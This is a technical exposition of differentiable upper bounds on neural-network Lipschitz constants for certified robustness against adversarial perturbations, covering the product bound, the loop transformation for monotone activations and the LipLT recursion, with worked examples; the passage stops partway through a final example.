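# Differentiable upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant of neural networks, and layers built from monotone activations

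## What a Lipschitz constant says about a classifier, and why it has to be bounded

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a classifier's input that makes the classifier give a different answer. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) is motivated by such changes, which in image recognition can be too faint for a person to notice. Many early defences were supported only by tests against the attacks known at the time, and many of them failed. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) recounts that Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, a once prominent method that distils a network into itself, and that Athalye and colleagues found that many defences published at one 2018 conference did not adequately protect their networks. The alternative is a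 certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction, whatever attack is used.

The Lipschitz constant gives one of the simplest proofs of this kind. For a function f it is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. If L is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. The constant is global if the inequality covers every pair of inputs, and local if it covers only the pairs within some region, such as a small ball around one image. A local constant is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller, but each new region needs its own calculation. There is also a second way to read L, which Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, take from a theorem of Rademacher: it is the steepest slope of the function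 anywhere, or more exactly the largest norm that the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) reaches at any input.

### From the constant to a certified radius

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, and predicts the class with the highest score. The logit margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right, and an attacker has to bring it down to zero to change the prediction.

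How far the attacker must move the input for that follows in two steps. Take any rival class i. The difference z_y − z_i is the inner product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and this second vector has length √2. So if the logit vector moves by some distance, the difference changes by at most √2 times that distance. The logit vector in turn moves by at most L times the length of the perturbation δ. Putting these together, the difference falls by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, and it stays positive for every rival as long as

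‖δ‖ < (logit margin) / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this and train networks with it. The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class.

Suppose a network assigns an image the logits 7, 4 and 1, the first class is correct, and L is 5. The margin is 3 and the certified radius is 3 / (1.414 × 5), or about 0.42. For a 28 × 28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that length could shift every pixel by 0.015, roughly four of the 256 grey levels, or change a single pixel by 0.42. If we can only prove that L is at most 500, the certified radius shrinks to 0.0042, about one grey level in one pixel, even though the network and its true robustness are unchanged.

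The factor √2 applies to Euclidean distance. For a general p-norm, with L measured in the same norm, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give the factor as 2^(1−1/p) in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, which is 1 for p = 1 and 2 for the maximum norm (p = ∞). The Euclidean factor allows for the worst case, in which two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Using a separate constant for each pair of classes can make the bound less pessimistic.

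A large margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every margin but also doubles L, so the radius doesn't change. Fazlyab and colleagues also point out that common training losses such as cross-entropy enlarge the logit margin without necessarily moving the decision boundary away from the data, because the network may vary rapidly near the boundary.

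### The product bound

Using the certificate requires a value for L. A feedforward network alternates linear maps with activations, which are fixed one-dimensional functions applied to each coordinate. The Lipschitz constant of each piece is easy to find.

For a linear layer x ↦ Wx + b, the bias b cancels when two outputs are subtracted, so the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This factor is the spectral norm ‖W‖₂, the largest singular value of W. A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and ½ triples vectors along the first axis and halves them along the second, so its spectral norm is 3. A convolution is also linear, so its spectral norm is defined in the same way.

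Constants multiply when functions follow one another. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖.

When two functions are added, the triangle inequality gives L_f + L_g. In both cases the result is an upper bound on the constant of the combination, which may be smaller. For a network with K linear layers and activations whose own constant is at most 1, the first rule gives the product bound:

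L ≤ ‖W_K‖₂ · … · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖W₁‖₂.

Scaman and Virmaux trace it to the 2014 paper by Szegedy and others on adversarial examples. The second rule covers skip connections, so a block that adds its input to the output of a function with constant c has a constant of at most 1 + c.

The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the next layer stretches most, which usually doesn't happen. For example, if one layer multiplies the two coordinates by 2 and ½, and the next multiplies them by ½ and 2, together they leave every vector unchanged. The true constant is therefore 1, but the product bound is 4. Errors of this kind multiply with depth.

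Some architectures have no finite global Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues cite a proof by Kim and others that standard dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformers, becomes steeper without limit as its inputs grow. The product bound therefore applies to fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, but not to a standard transformer on unrestricted inputs.

### Why not compute the constant exactly

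The Lipschitz constant is hard to compute exactly even for a network with one hidden layer. The most common activation, the ReLU, is max(0, x), whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Wherever the pattern of active and inactive units stays fixed, the network is linear, with the matrix M₂ · diag(σ) · M₁, where σ is a list of zeros and ones. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm over all patterns that some input can produce, and with 100 hidden units there may be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Scaman and Virmaux show that a fast algorithm for this search could also maximize a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is known to be NP-hard. Computing the constant is therefore NP-hard too, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the size of the network unless P = NP.

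Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, prove that for the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms it is hard to approximate the constant even within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extend the hardness of exact computation for two-layer networks to every p-norm and examine whether a low input dimension d makes the problem easier. A brute-force method can list all linear regions of a network with ℓ layers and n units per layer in time of order n^((ℓ−1)d), times a polynomial factor. They show that this running time is essentially the best possible under a standard complexity assumption. For networks with three or more layers, approximation within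 any constant factor is also hard.

These worst-case results rule out a general fast method that is always accurate. Good bounds are still possible for particular trained networks, and integer programming does find exact local constants for small ones. But any fast method that applies to all networks must be inaccurate on some of them, and whether it can certify anything depends on whether it overestimates or underestimates the constant.

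### Upper bounds and sampled estimates

The certified radius has L in its denominator, so overestimating L makes the radius shorter than necessary but still safe. If L is underestimated, the radius is too long, and an input within it may change the prediction.

The obvious way to estimate L is to compute the slope at many inputs and keep the largest value. Since the true constant is the largest slope over all inputs, the estimate can only be too low. Scaman and Virmaux measured the error on small ReLU networks with two-dimensional input, for which a fine grid search comes very close to the true constant:

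| Layers | Estimate from the dataset | Grid search | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.36 | 6.56 | 33.04 |
| 5 | 6.77 | 7.1 | 134.4 |
| 7 | 5.4 | 6.51 | 294.6 |
| 10 | 10.04 | 17.1 | 19,248.2 |

For the ten-layer network, the estimate from the dataset would give a radius 70 per cent larger than the constant supports. A search for steep points by simulated annealing did worse, finding only 5.77. The product bound is safe in every row, but it overshoots by a factor of 5 at four layers and more than 1,100 at ten. For AlexNet, an early image-recognition network of practical size, the same authors obtained a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷. With that bound, a logit margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, thousands of times smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel.

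Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the sampled estimate and the product bound for ResNet50, a standard residual network, on the ImageNet photographs. They argue that the sampled estimate is much closer than the bound to the constant that matters on and near real data. In a toy problem with two-dimensional input, the estimate was 135.8 from the training points and 144.2 from a million points spread over the whole input region, while the upper bound was 389.1. This is persuasive as a description of how networks behave, but it does not provide a certificate, because an attacker can search for the inputs that the sample missed. CLEVER, a more refined sampling method that fits an extreme-value distribution to sampled slopes, also gives no formal guarantee, as Luo and colleagues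 point out.

Sampling can still show where a certificate loses strength. For a network trained without any regularization, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that their upper bound was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. Replacing the global constant with the local one would have gained only a further factor of 1.13, and the remaining gap to the smallest successful attack was a factor of 1.82. The figure of 40 is somewhat too high, because the largest slope they found underestimates the true constant, but in that network the looseness of the bound clearly weakened the certificate far more than using a global constant did.

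### A bound for every training step

Certifying a finished network requires calculating the bound only once, so the calculation can be slow. Enlarging the certified radii during training puts the bound in the loss function, and the optimizer then needs its derivative with respect to all the weights at every step. Khromov and Singh put a typical ResNet50 training run at about 106,000 gradient evaluations. The bound therefore has to be valid, tight, and fast to compute and differentiate, and each of the methods above lacks at least one of these properties. The product bound is valid but loose. It is also very fast, and Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that computing it takes about as much work as adding one example to each batch. Sampled slopes come closer to the true constant but don't guarantee an upper bound, and at full scale they are slow too, since a pass over all of ImageNet takes nearly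 as much computation as a whole training run. Semidefinite programs, a class of convex optimization problems, give valid and much tighter bounds, but Fazlyab and colleagues consider them restricted to small models.

A loose bound does more harm in training than in a single certificate. If the bound stays 40 times larger than the true constant, a training loss that requires a certified radius of 0.1 constrains the network as much as an exact bound would for a radius of 4. This will probably over-regularize the network, constraining it more than the desired robustness requires and reducing its accuracy. In the extreme case, the best solution is a constant function, which is robust to every perturbation but useless as a classifier. Fazlyab and colleagues give over-regularization as their reason for wanting a more accurate bound, although any valid bound would keep the certificate sound.

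### What the product bound leaves out

One source of looseness is cheap to remove, at least in part, because it concerns only the activation. An activation φ is slope-restricted in the interval [α, β] if

α ≤ (φ(x) − φ(x′)) / (x − x′) ≤ β

for any two different points x and x′. It is monotone, meaning that it never decreases, when α is at least 0. ReLU has the interval [0, 1]. Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope a for negative inputs, has [a, 1]. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(x), which equals 1 at the origin and approaches 0 far from it, so its interval is [0, 1]. The sigmoid s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has slope s(1 − s), which peaks at ¼, and its interval is [0, ¼]. Scaman and Virmaux had listed the sigmoid's constant as 1, and Luo and colleagues correct this. The older value is valid but four times too large, and over ten activation layers the excess comes to a factor of about a million. Not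 every popular activation is monotone: GELU and Swish dip slightly for some negative inputs, so for them α is below 0.

The general product bound multiplies the spectral norms by one factor of β for each activation layer. It does not depend on the lower slope α, so its value would not change if α fell to −β, as Fazlyab and colleagues observe of the equivalent bound for a single residual layer.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows how the product bound can be too large. Let f(x) = φ(x) + φ(−x). The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so with β = 1 the product bound is 2. If φ is the absolute value, whose slopes fill the interval [−1, 1], then f(x) = 2|x| and the bound is exact. If φ is ReLU, then f(x) = |x|, the true constant is 1, and the bound is twice too large. With ReLU the two hidden units are never active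 together, so their slopes cannot add up. The product bound is the same for both activations, so a formula has to contain α to distinguish them. The loop transformation introduces α by moving a linear part of the activation into the linear part of the layer.

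## How monotone activations tighten the bound for one layer

Fazlyab and colleagues derive their one-layer bound for a residual layer,

h(x) = Hx + Gφ(Wx).

Here W maps the input to a set of hidden units, φ acts on each unit separately, G maps the result to the output, and H maps the input to the output without an activation. This is an ordinary network with one hidden layer when H = 0, such as φ(x) + φ(−x), and a standard residual block when H is the identity matrix. A bias inside φ would change where each slope occurs but not the range of slopes, so we can leave it out.

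### The bound that ignores α

The rules for sums and compositions from the previous section give a first bound. The linear path has constant ‖H‖. The output of each hidden unit changes by at most β times the change in its input, so φ as a whole has a constant of at most β, and the path through the hidden units has a constant of at most β‖G‖‖W‖. Adding the two gives

L ≤ ‖H‖ + β‖G‖‖W‖,

which is the product-style bound for this layer.

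The derivation uses only β, so it gives the same bound for any activation with slopes in [−β, β]. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) describes this bound as "agnostic to the value of α".

For some activations in that wider class, the bound is exact. Let H = 1, G = −1 and W = 1, so that h(x) = x − φ(x) and the bound is 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is the absolute value, h(x) = 2x for negative x, which has slope 2, so no valid bound based on β alone can be less than 2 for these weights. But if φ is ReLU, h(x) = min(0, x), whose slope never exceeds 1.

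### The loop transformation

Let c = (α + β)/2, the midpoint of the slope interval, and subtract the line cz from the activation:

ψ(z) = φ(z) − cz.

Between any two points, the slope of ψ is the slope of φ minus c. It therefore lies between α − c = −(β − α)/2 and β − c = (β − α)/2, so ψ is Lipschitz with constant (β − α)/2. For both ReLU and tanh, c = ½. ReLU gives ψ(z) = |z|/2, and tanh gives ψ(z) = tanh z − z/2, whose slope is ½ at the origin and close to −½ far from it. In both cases ψ is not monotone, but its Lipschitz constant is half that of φ.

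Substituting φ(z) = ψ(z) + cz into the layer gives

h(x) = (H + cGW)x + Gψ(Wx).

This is the same function as before, with the same output for every input. Only the division into a linear and a nonlinear part has changed. Applying the same rules to the new division gives the transformed bound:

L ≤ ‖H + ((α + β)/2)GW‖ + ((β − α)/2)‖G‖‖W‖.

Both bounds need three matrix norms. They also hold for any p-norm if the matrix norms are the corresponding operator norms, because the argument about individual units works for every p-norm.

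To prove that the transformed bound is never worse for a monotone activation, apply two standard inequalities to its first term:

‖H + cGW‖ ≤ ‖H‖ + c‖GW‖ ≤ ‖H‖ + c‖G‖‖W‖.

Adding the second term of the bound, ((β − α)/2)‖G‖‖W‖, brings the coefficient of ‖G‖‖W‖ to (α + β)/2 + (β − α)/2 = β, which gives the product-style bound. The new bound is tighter when either inequality is strict. The first is strict if H and GW partly cancel, and the second is strict if G does not fully stretch the directions that W stretches most. The product-style bound cannot reflect either effect because it takes the norms of H, G and W separately.

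The name comes from the study of feedback systems. Fazlyab and colleagues cite Desoer and Vidyasagar's textbook on the subject and a book by Boyd and others on linear matrix inequalities in control. In a classic problem from that field, the output of a linear system passes through a nonlinear component and returns to the input, forming a closed loop. Often the engineer knows only that the component's graph lies between two lines through the origin, with slopes α and β. Subtracting a linear function from the component and adding it to the linear system leaves the loop's overall behaviour unchanged. If that function has slope (α + β)/2, the limits on the component become symmetric, and a single number bounds how strongly it can amplify a signal. The small-gain theorem then guarantees stability if this number times the amplification of the linear system is below 1. A feedforward layer has no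 loop to stabilize, but the same algebra applies, with a limit on the slope between any two points on the activation's graph replacing the two lines through the origin.

### Worked examples

For x − ReLU(x), the transformed bound is |1 − ½| + ½ · 1 · 1 = 1, which is the true constant, while the product-style bound is 2. The transformed bound is smaller because H = 1 and GW = −1 have opposite signs and partly cancel. For x + ReLU(x), the signs match, so nothing cancels and the transformed bound is 1½ + ½ = 2, the same as the product-style bound. Both are exact because the slope is 2 for positive x.

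The two-unit network φ(x) + φ(−x) from the previous section has H = 0, ‖G‖‖W‖ = 2, and GW = 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0. With ReLU, the transformed bound is 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, which is again exact. With the absolute value, α = −1 and β = 1, so the shift c is zero and the bound remains at 2, which is also exact.

The transformed bound is not always exact. For example, suppose a ReLU layer has H = 0, W = diag(2, 1) and G = diag(1, 2). W and G both have norm 2, so the product-style bound is 4. GW = diag(2, 2) also has norm 2, so the transformed bound is ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3. The layer computes 2·ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂), so its true Lipschitz constant is 2.

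The remaining excess comes from the term ½‖G‖‖W‖, which covers every map ψ with Lipschitz constant ½. Such a map could move the signal from the first hidden unit, where W is large, to the second, where G is large, but an activation that acts on each unit separately cannot. A refinement from the semidefinite methods accounts for this with a diagonal matrix T and lowers the bound in this example to 2.

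### Whether another shift would do better

We could subtract some other line γz from the activation. The remainder φ(z) − γz then has slopes between α − γ and β − γ, so its Lipschitz constant is the distance from γ to the farther end of [α, β], which is (β − α)/2 + |γ − c|. The bound becomes

L(γ) = ‖H + γGW‖ + ((β − α)/2 + |γ − c|) · ‖G‖‖W‖.

Fazlyab and colleagues prove that c is the best choice of γ when H = 0. The first term is then |γ| · ‖GW‖. Moving γ from c towards zero by a distance t reduces the first term by t‖GW‖ and raises the second by t‖G‖‖W‖, which is at least as much. Moving γ above c, or from zero to negative values, raises both terms. Setting γ = 0 gives the product-style bound. In the diagonal-matrix example, L(γ) is 4 at γ = 0, 3.5 at ¼, 3 at ½, 4.5 at ¾ and 6 at 1.

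For other H, Fazlyab and colleagues write that the best γ is "not analytic in general". However, γ = c minimizes the whole bound for every H, even though there is no general formula for the γ that minimizes the first term alone, the largest singular value ‖H + γGW‖. Changing γ from c to c + t, where t may be negative, changes the matrix H + γGW by tGW. By the triangle inequality, its norm can fall by at most |t| · ‖GW‖. The second term rises by |t| · ‖G‖‖W‖, which is at least as large, so the sum cannot fall.

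The midpoint need not be the only optimum. For x − ReLU(x), every γ from ½ to 1 gives the bound 1. If all hidden units have the same slope interval, giving each unit its own shift doesn't improve on the midpoint. The same argument applies with Γ − cI in place of t, where Γ is the diagonal matrix of these shifts. A tighter bound therefore needs a better estimate of the nonlinear part Gψ(Wx).

### How much one layer can gain

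For ReLU with H = 0, the transformed bound is

½(‖GW‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖).

‖GW‖ cannot be negative, so this bound is at least half of ‖G‖‖W‖ and improves on the product-style bound by at most a factor of 2. The two-unit network above achieves the full factor of 2 because its GW is zero.

Combettes and Pesquet (2019), in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*, had already obtained this formula by another route. They call an operator averaged with constant a if it equals (1 − a) times the identity plus a times some map with Lipschitz constant at most 1. ReLU has a = ½, because max(0, z) = ½z + ½|z|. For an activation acting on single numbers, the condition is equivalent to slopes in [1 − 2a, 1]. Their bound for two linear maps with such an activation between them is

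(1 − a)‖GW‖ + a‖G‖‖W‖,

which is the transformed bound with α = 1 − 2a, β = 1 and H = 0. What Fazlyab and colleagues add for a single layer is the linear path H and an arbitrary upper slope β.

The linear path can make the improvement larger. For example, x/2 − ReLU(x) equals −|x|/2, so its true Lipschitz constant is ½. The product-style bound is ½ + 1 = 1½, while the transformed bound is |½ − ½| + ½ = ½, which is three times smaller. ReLU allows no larger improvement, because ‖H‖ is at most ‖H + ½GW‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖. The product-style bound is therefore at most ‖H + ½GW‖ + 1½‖G‖‖W‖, which is at most three times the transformed bound.

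With H = 0, the gain vanishes when ‖GW‖ = ‖G‖‖W‖. This happens when W sends the vector it stretches most to a direction that G also stretches most, so that the leading left singular vector of W aligns with the leading right singular vector of G. The product-style bound is then often exact. If some input activates all the hidden units of a ReLU layer, the layer acts near that input as the linear map GW, and its Lipschitz constant is then exactly ‖G‖‖W‖.

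Changing one sign in the two-unit network gives an exception. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1. Here G = (1, −1) is the transpose of the column W, and both bounds are 2. If we replace ReLU with tanh, which has the same slope interval [0, 1], the function becomes 2 tanh x, whose slope at the origin is 2. So no bound that depends only on the weights and the slope interval can be lower than 2 for this network. A tighter bound would have to use the fact that the two ReLU units are never active together.

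Combettes and Pesquet work out an intermediate case, equivalent to a network with two hidden tanh units between two 2 × 2 weight matrices. The product-style bound is about 66.29 and ‖GW‖ is about 54.72, so the transformed bound is 60.50. A small perturbation at one chosen input moves the output 58.18 times as far, so the Lipschitz constant is at least that. Taking the largest norm over every combination of the slopes 0 and 1 in the hidden units gives an upper bound of 59.54, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. The transformed bound is therefore between 2 and 4 per cent too high, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the product-style bound. The transformation removes most of the excess here, although it lowers the bound by a factor of only 1.1.

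### Activations that are not quite monotone

The derivation of the transformed bound does not assume α ≥ 0. If α is slightly negative, the midpoint moves down and the interval becomes wider, but the formula stays valid. The proof that the transformed bound is never worse than the product-style bound requires only a non-negative midpoint, that is, α ≥ −β.

For GELU, we can calculate the slope interval directly. The function is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its slope is Φ(z) + zp(z), with p the normal density, and the derivative of this slope is (2 − z²)p(z). The extreme slopes therefore occur at z = −√2 and z = √2, where they are about −0.129 and 1.129. Because the slopes at z and −z always add up to 1, the midpoint is ½, as for ReLU, but the remainder ψ has constant 0.629 instead of 0.5. With H = 0, the transformed bound for GELU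 is

0.5‖GW‖ + 0.629‖G‖‖W‖.

Assuming GELU's slopes lie in [0, 1] would make the certificate unsound. For a single unit with both weights equal to 1, this assumption gives a bound of 1, but GELU's slope reaches 1.129.

Combettes and Pesquet multiply Swish, z·s(z) with s the sigmoid, by 10/11 so that its slope does not exceed 1. They find that the scaled function has averagedness constant a ≈ 0.546, which corresponds to a minimum slope of about −0.09. The sine and the absolute value have a = 1, so the formula gives the product-style bound for them.

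For H = 0 in general, the gain is largest when GW = 0, where it is 2β/(β − α):

| Activation | Slope interval | Shift c | Constant of ψ | Largest gain for H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 | [0.1, 1] | 0.55 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| ReLU, tanh | [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sigmoid | [0, 0.25] | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Swish × 10/11 | [−0.09, 1] | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| GELU | [−0.13, 1.13] | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.80 |
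| Absolute value, sine | [−1, 1] | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The small dips in GELU and Swish thus reduce the gain by about a tenth of its maximum. Combettes and Pesquet also prove that their bound never decreases as a rises, and they therefore suggest that monotone activations are preferable for stability. But their result compares activations with the same weights, and training with a different activation would produce different weights.

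## Extending the bound to a whole network

The simplest way to use the one-layer bound in a deeper network is to divide the network into parts with one activation layer each and multiply their bounds. Take a network with three weight matrices and two ReLU layers,

f(x) = W₂φ(W₁φ(W₀x)), with W₀ = diag(2, 1), W₁ = diag(1, 2) and W₂ = diag(2, 1).

Each matrix has norm 2, so the product bound is 8. The network computes 4·ReLU(x₁) and 2·ReLU(x₂), so its true constant is 4. The part W₁φ(W₀x) is the diagonal example from the previous section, which has a transformed bound of 3. Multiplying by ‖W₂‖ gives 6 for the whole network, but this bound doesn't account for any cancellation between W₂ and W₁. LipLT, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, transforms every activation layer before taking any norms and gives a bound of 5.

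### The recursion for a plain network

Let y₀ = W₀x and y_k = W_kφ(y_{k−1}). Each y_k is a pre-activation, the vector that enters the next activation layer, and the last one is the network's output. As before, c = (α + β)/2 is the midpoint of the slope interval and ψ(z) = φ(z) − cz is the remainder. Write r = (β − α)/2 for the Lipschitz constant of ψ. Replacing φ(z) by cz + ψ(z) in the first two layers gives

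y₁ = cW₁W₀x + W₁ψ(y₀),

y₂ = cW₂y₁ + W₂ψ(y₁) = c²W₂W₁W₀x + cW₂W₁ψ(y₀) + W₂ψ(y₁).

One term of y₂ is linear in x, and each of the others is a remainder followed only by linear maps.

Now compare two inputs and bound how far each term can move. The linear term moves at most c²‖W₂W₁W₀‖ times as far as the input. For the middle term, y₀ moves at most m₀ = ‖W₀‖ times as far, ψ multiplies this by at most r, and the matrices after it contribute c‖W₂W₁‖. The last term works the same way with m₁, the bound already found for y₁. Adding the three gives m₂, and continuing through the layers gives

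m_k = c^k ‖W_k ⋯ W₀‖ + r · Σ_{i=1}^{k} c^{k−i} ‖W_k ⋯ W_i‖ · m_{i−1}.

Every m_k depends on all the earlier ones, so a cancellation between two early layers lowers the bounds for all later layers as well.

For ReLU, c and r are both ½. In the example, W₁W₀ and W₂W₁ both equal diag(2, 2), and W₂W₁W₀ = diag(4, 2). The recursion gives

- m₀ = 2,
- m₁ = ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 · 2 = 3,
- m₂ = ¼ · 4 + ¼ · 2 · 2 + ½ · 2 · 3 = 5.

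To see that the result is never worse than the product bound when α ≥ 0, suppose that this already holds for m₀ to m_{k−1}. Replace the norm of each matrix product in the formula by the product of the norms, which can only increase it. Every term then contains ‖W_k‖ ⋯ ‖W₀‖, with the total coefficient

c^k + r · Σ_{i=1}^{k} c^{k−i} β^{i−1}.

Because r = β − c, the sum telescopes to β^k − c^k, so the coefficient is β^k, which is the product bound. If c is positive, the two bounds are equal only when ‖W_k ⋯ W₀‖ = ‖W_k‖ ⋯ ‖W₀‖, which requires an input direction that each matrix in turn stretches by its full norm.

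### An average over ways of cutting the chain

For two ReLU layers, inserting the formula for m₁ into the one for m₂ gives

m₂ = ¼ (‖W₂W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂W₁‖‖W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁W₀‖ + ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖‖W₀‖).

Each term corresponds to one way of cutting the chain of matrices into blocks, with a possible cut at each activation layer. In the example, the terms are 4, 4, 4 and 8, and their average is 5. A chain with k activation layers can be cut in 2^k ways, and m_k is the product of the block norms, averaged over all of them.

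Combettes and Pesquet published this average before LipLT, and Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the LipLT recursion gives the same number for slopes in [0, 1]. Combettes and Pesquet's theorem also covers other averagedness constants. If activation layer i has constant a_i, a term's weight includes the factor a_i if there is a cut at that layer and 1 − a_i if there isn't. The bound is therefore the expected product of block norms when we cut at each layer independently with probability a_i. This probability is ½ for ReLU and 1 for the absolute value, so with the absolute value we cut at every layer.

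Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give a short proof that shows where the cuts come from. Wherever the network is differentiable, its Jacobian is

W_k D_k ⋯ W₁ D₁ W₀,

where D_i is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the activations in layer i, all between 0 and 1. Write each D_i as ½(I + Z_i), so that the entries of Z_i lie between −1 and 1, and multiply out. In each of the 2^k resulting products, layer i contributes either I, which joins the matrices on its two sides into one block, or Z_i, which separates them. No Z_i has a norm above 1, so the triangle inequality gives the average.

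### How much the average can gain

For k ReLU layers, the fully cut chain contributes 2^−k times the product bound, and no other term is negative. The new bound can therefore be at most 2^k times smaller than the product bound. For Swish scaled by 10/11, where a is about 0.546, the limit is about 1.83^k. With ten activation layers, these limits are 1,024 for ReLU and about 425 for the scaled Swish.

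Some networks reach the limit. The two-unit network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes |x|, and so does a chain of k copies of it. The chain's true Lipschitz constant is 1, but its product bound is 2^k because each copy contributes a factor of 2. Neighbouring weight matrices in the chain multiply to zero, because (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. Every term except the fully cut one vanishes, so the average is 2^k / 2^k = 1 at any depth.

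The improvement is much smaller for typical matrices. Combettes and Pesquet drew 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. The new bound was on average 0.67 times the product bound and at best 0.51 times, while the lowest possible ratio for two activation layers is 0.25. The largest norm over all 65,536 combinations of the slopes 0 and 1 was on average 0.45 times the product bound, so about a third of the new bound was still excess. The improvement can be larger for trained networks, but Fazlyab and colleagues measured a factor of only about 4 on an MNIST classifier with six activation layers, where the limit is 64.

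Because of this limit, the method also cannot make a very loose product bound tight. AlexNet has a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ and seven activation layers between its eight weight layers, so even the largest possible gain, a factor of 128, would leave a bound above 280,000.

As in a single layer, part of the remaining excess arises because the bound on ψ allows ψ to move signals between units. Combettes and Pesquet avoid this when no weight is negative. Each entry of the Jacobian is then a sum over paths through the network, and reducing a unit's slope cannot increase the entry, so ‖W_k ⋯ W₀‖ is a Lipschitz bound. In the example this gives 4, the true constant. However, trained networks usually have weights of both signs.

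### What the recursive form adds

Computing the average term by term takes 2^k products. The recursion needs only the norms of the (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 blocks of consecutive matrices. For ten activation layers, that means 66 norms instead of 1,024 products. The intermediate values m₀, m₁ and so on are also valid bounds for the corresponding parts of the network and require no extra computation.

Combettes and Pesquet had already stated an equivalent recursion as a special case of their theorem, so the idea isn't entirely new, although Fazlyab and colleagues present it as an advantage over the earlier work. LipLT adds the skip connections and arbitrary upper slope of the one-layer bound, and an implementation fast enough to run during training.

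### Skip connections

In a residual network, each layer has its own linear path:

x_{k+1} = H_k x_k + G_k φ(W_k x_k).

The pre-activation is now y_k = W_k x_k. The loop transformation replaces H_k by Ĥ_k = H_k + cG_kW_k, as it did for a single layer, and repeated substitution gives

m_{k+1} = ‖W_{k+1} Ĥ_k ⋯ Ĥ₀‖ + r · Σ_{j=0}^{k} ‖W_{k+1} Ĥ_k ⋯ Ĥ_{j+1} G_j‖ · m_j,

again with m₀ = ‖W₀‖. In the term for j = k there are no matrices Ĥ left, and the norm is ‖W_{k+1}G_k‖. For a network of L layers, setting W_L = I makes m_L a bound for the output. The plain recursion is the special case in which every H_k is zero and every G_k is the identity.

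Fazlyab and colleagues prove that this bound is never larger than the product of the layer bounds ‖H_k‖ + β‖G_k‖‖W_k‖. Their proof transforms one activation layer at a time, starting with the last, and uses the one-layer result to show that no step raises the bound.

A chain of L blocks x/2 − ReLU(x) shows how large the difference can become. Each block maps x to −|x|/2, so the chain's Lipschitz constant is 2^−L. Here H = ½, G = −1 and W = 1, so Ĥ is zero. The recursion then reduces to m_{k+1} = ½m_k and gives the exact value, while the product-style bound is 1.5^L. For ten blocks the two bounds are about 0.001 and 58, and they differ by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Multiplying the transformed bounds of the single blocks would also give the exact value here, because each of them is already exact.

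This gain exceeds 2^L, which is the upper limit only for plain networks. With skip connections, the gain has no fixed limit, because the linear paths of successive layers can cancel completely. For instance, if the matrices G_k are zero, two layers with H₁H₀ = 0 have a combined Lipschitz constant of zero, while ‖H₁‖‖H₀‖ can be arbitrarily large.

### Why the recursion follows the pre-activations

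We could also apply the same steps to the layer outputs x_k instead of the pre-activations y_k. Fazlyab and colleagues show that this gives a worse bound. Calling it m̂_k, with m̂₀ = 1, the recursion becomes

m̂_{k+1} = ‖Ĥ_k ⋯ Ĥ₀‖ + r · Σ_{j=0}^{k} ‖Ĥ_k ⋯ Ĥ_{j+1} G_j‖ · ‖W_j‖ · m̂_j.

This version bounds the input of activation layer j by multiplying the bound for x_j by a separate factor ‖W_j‖, so it ignores any cancellation between W_j and the matrices before it. The version for y_k instead puts W_j inside the norms.

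In the three-matrix example, the first layer's output x₁ = φ(W₀x) gets the bound ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2, and the transformation gains nothing because no matrix follows the activation. The second layer's output gets

¼ · 2 + ½ · (½ · 2 · 2 + 2 · 2) = 3.5.

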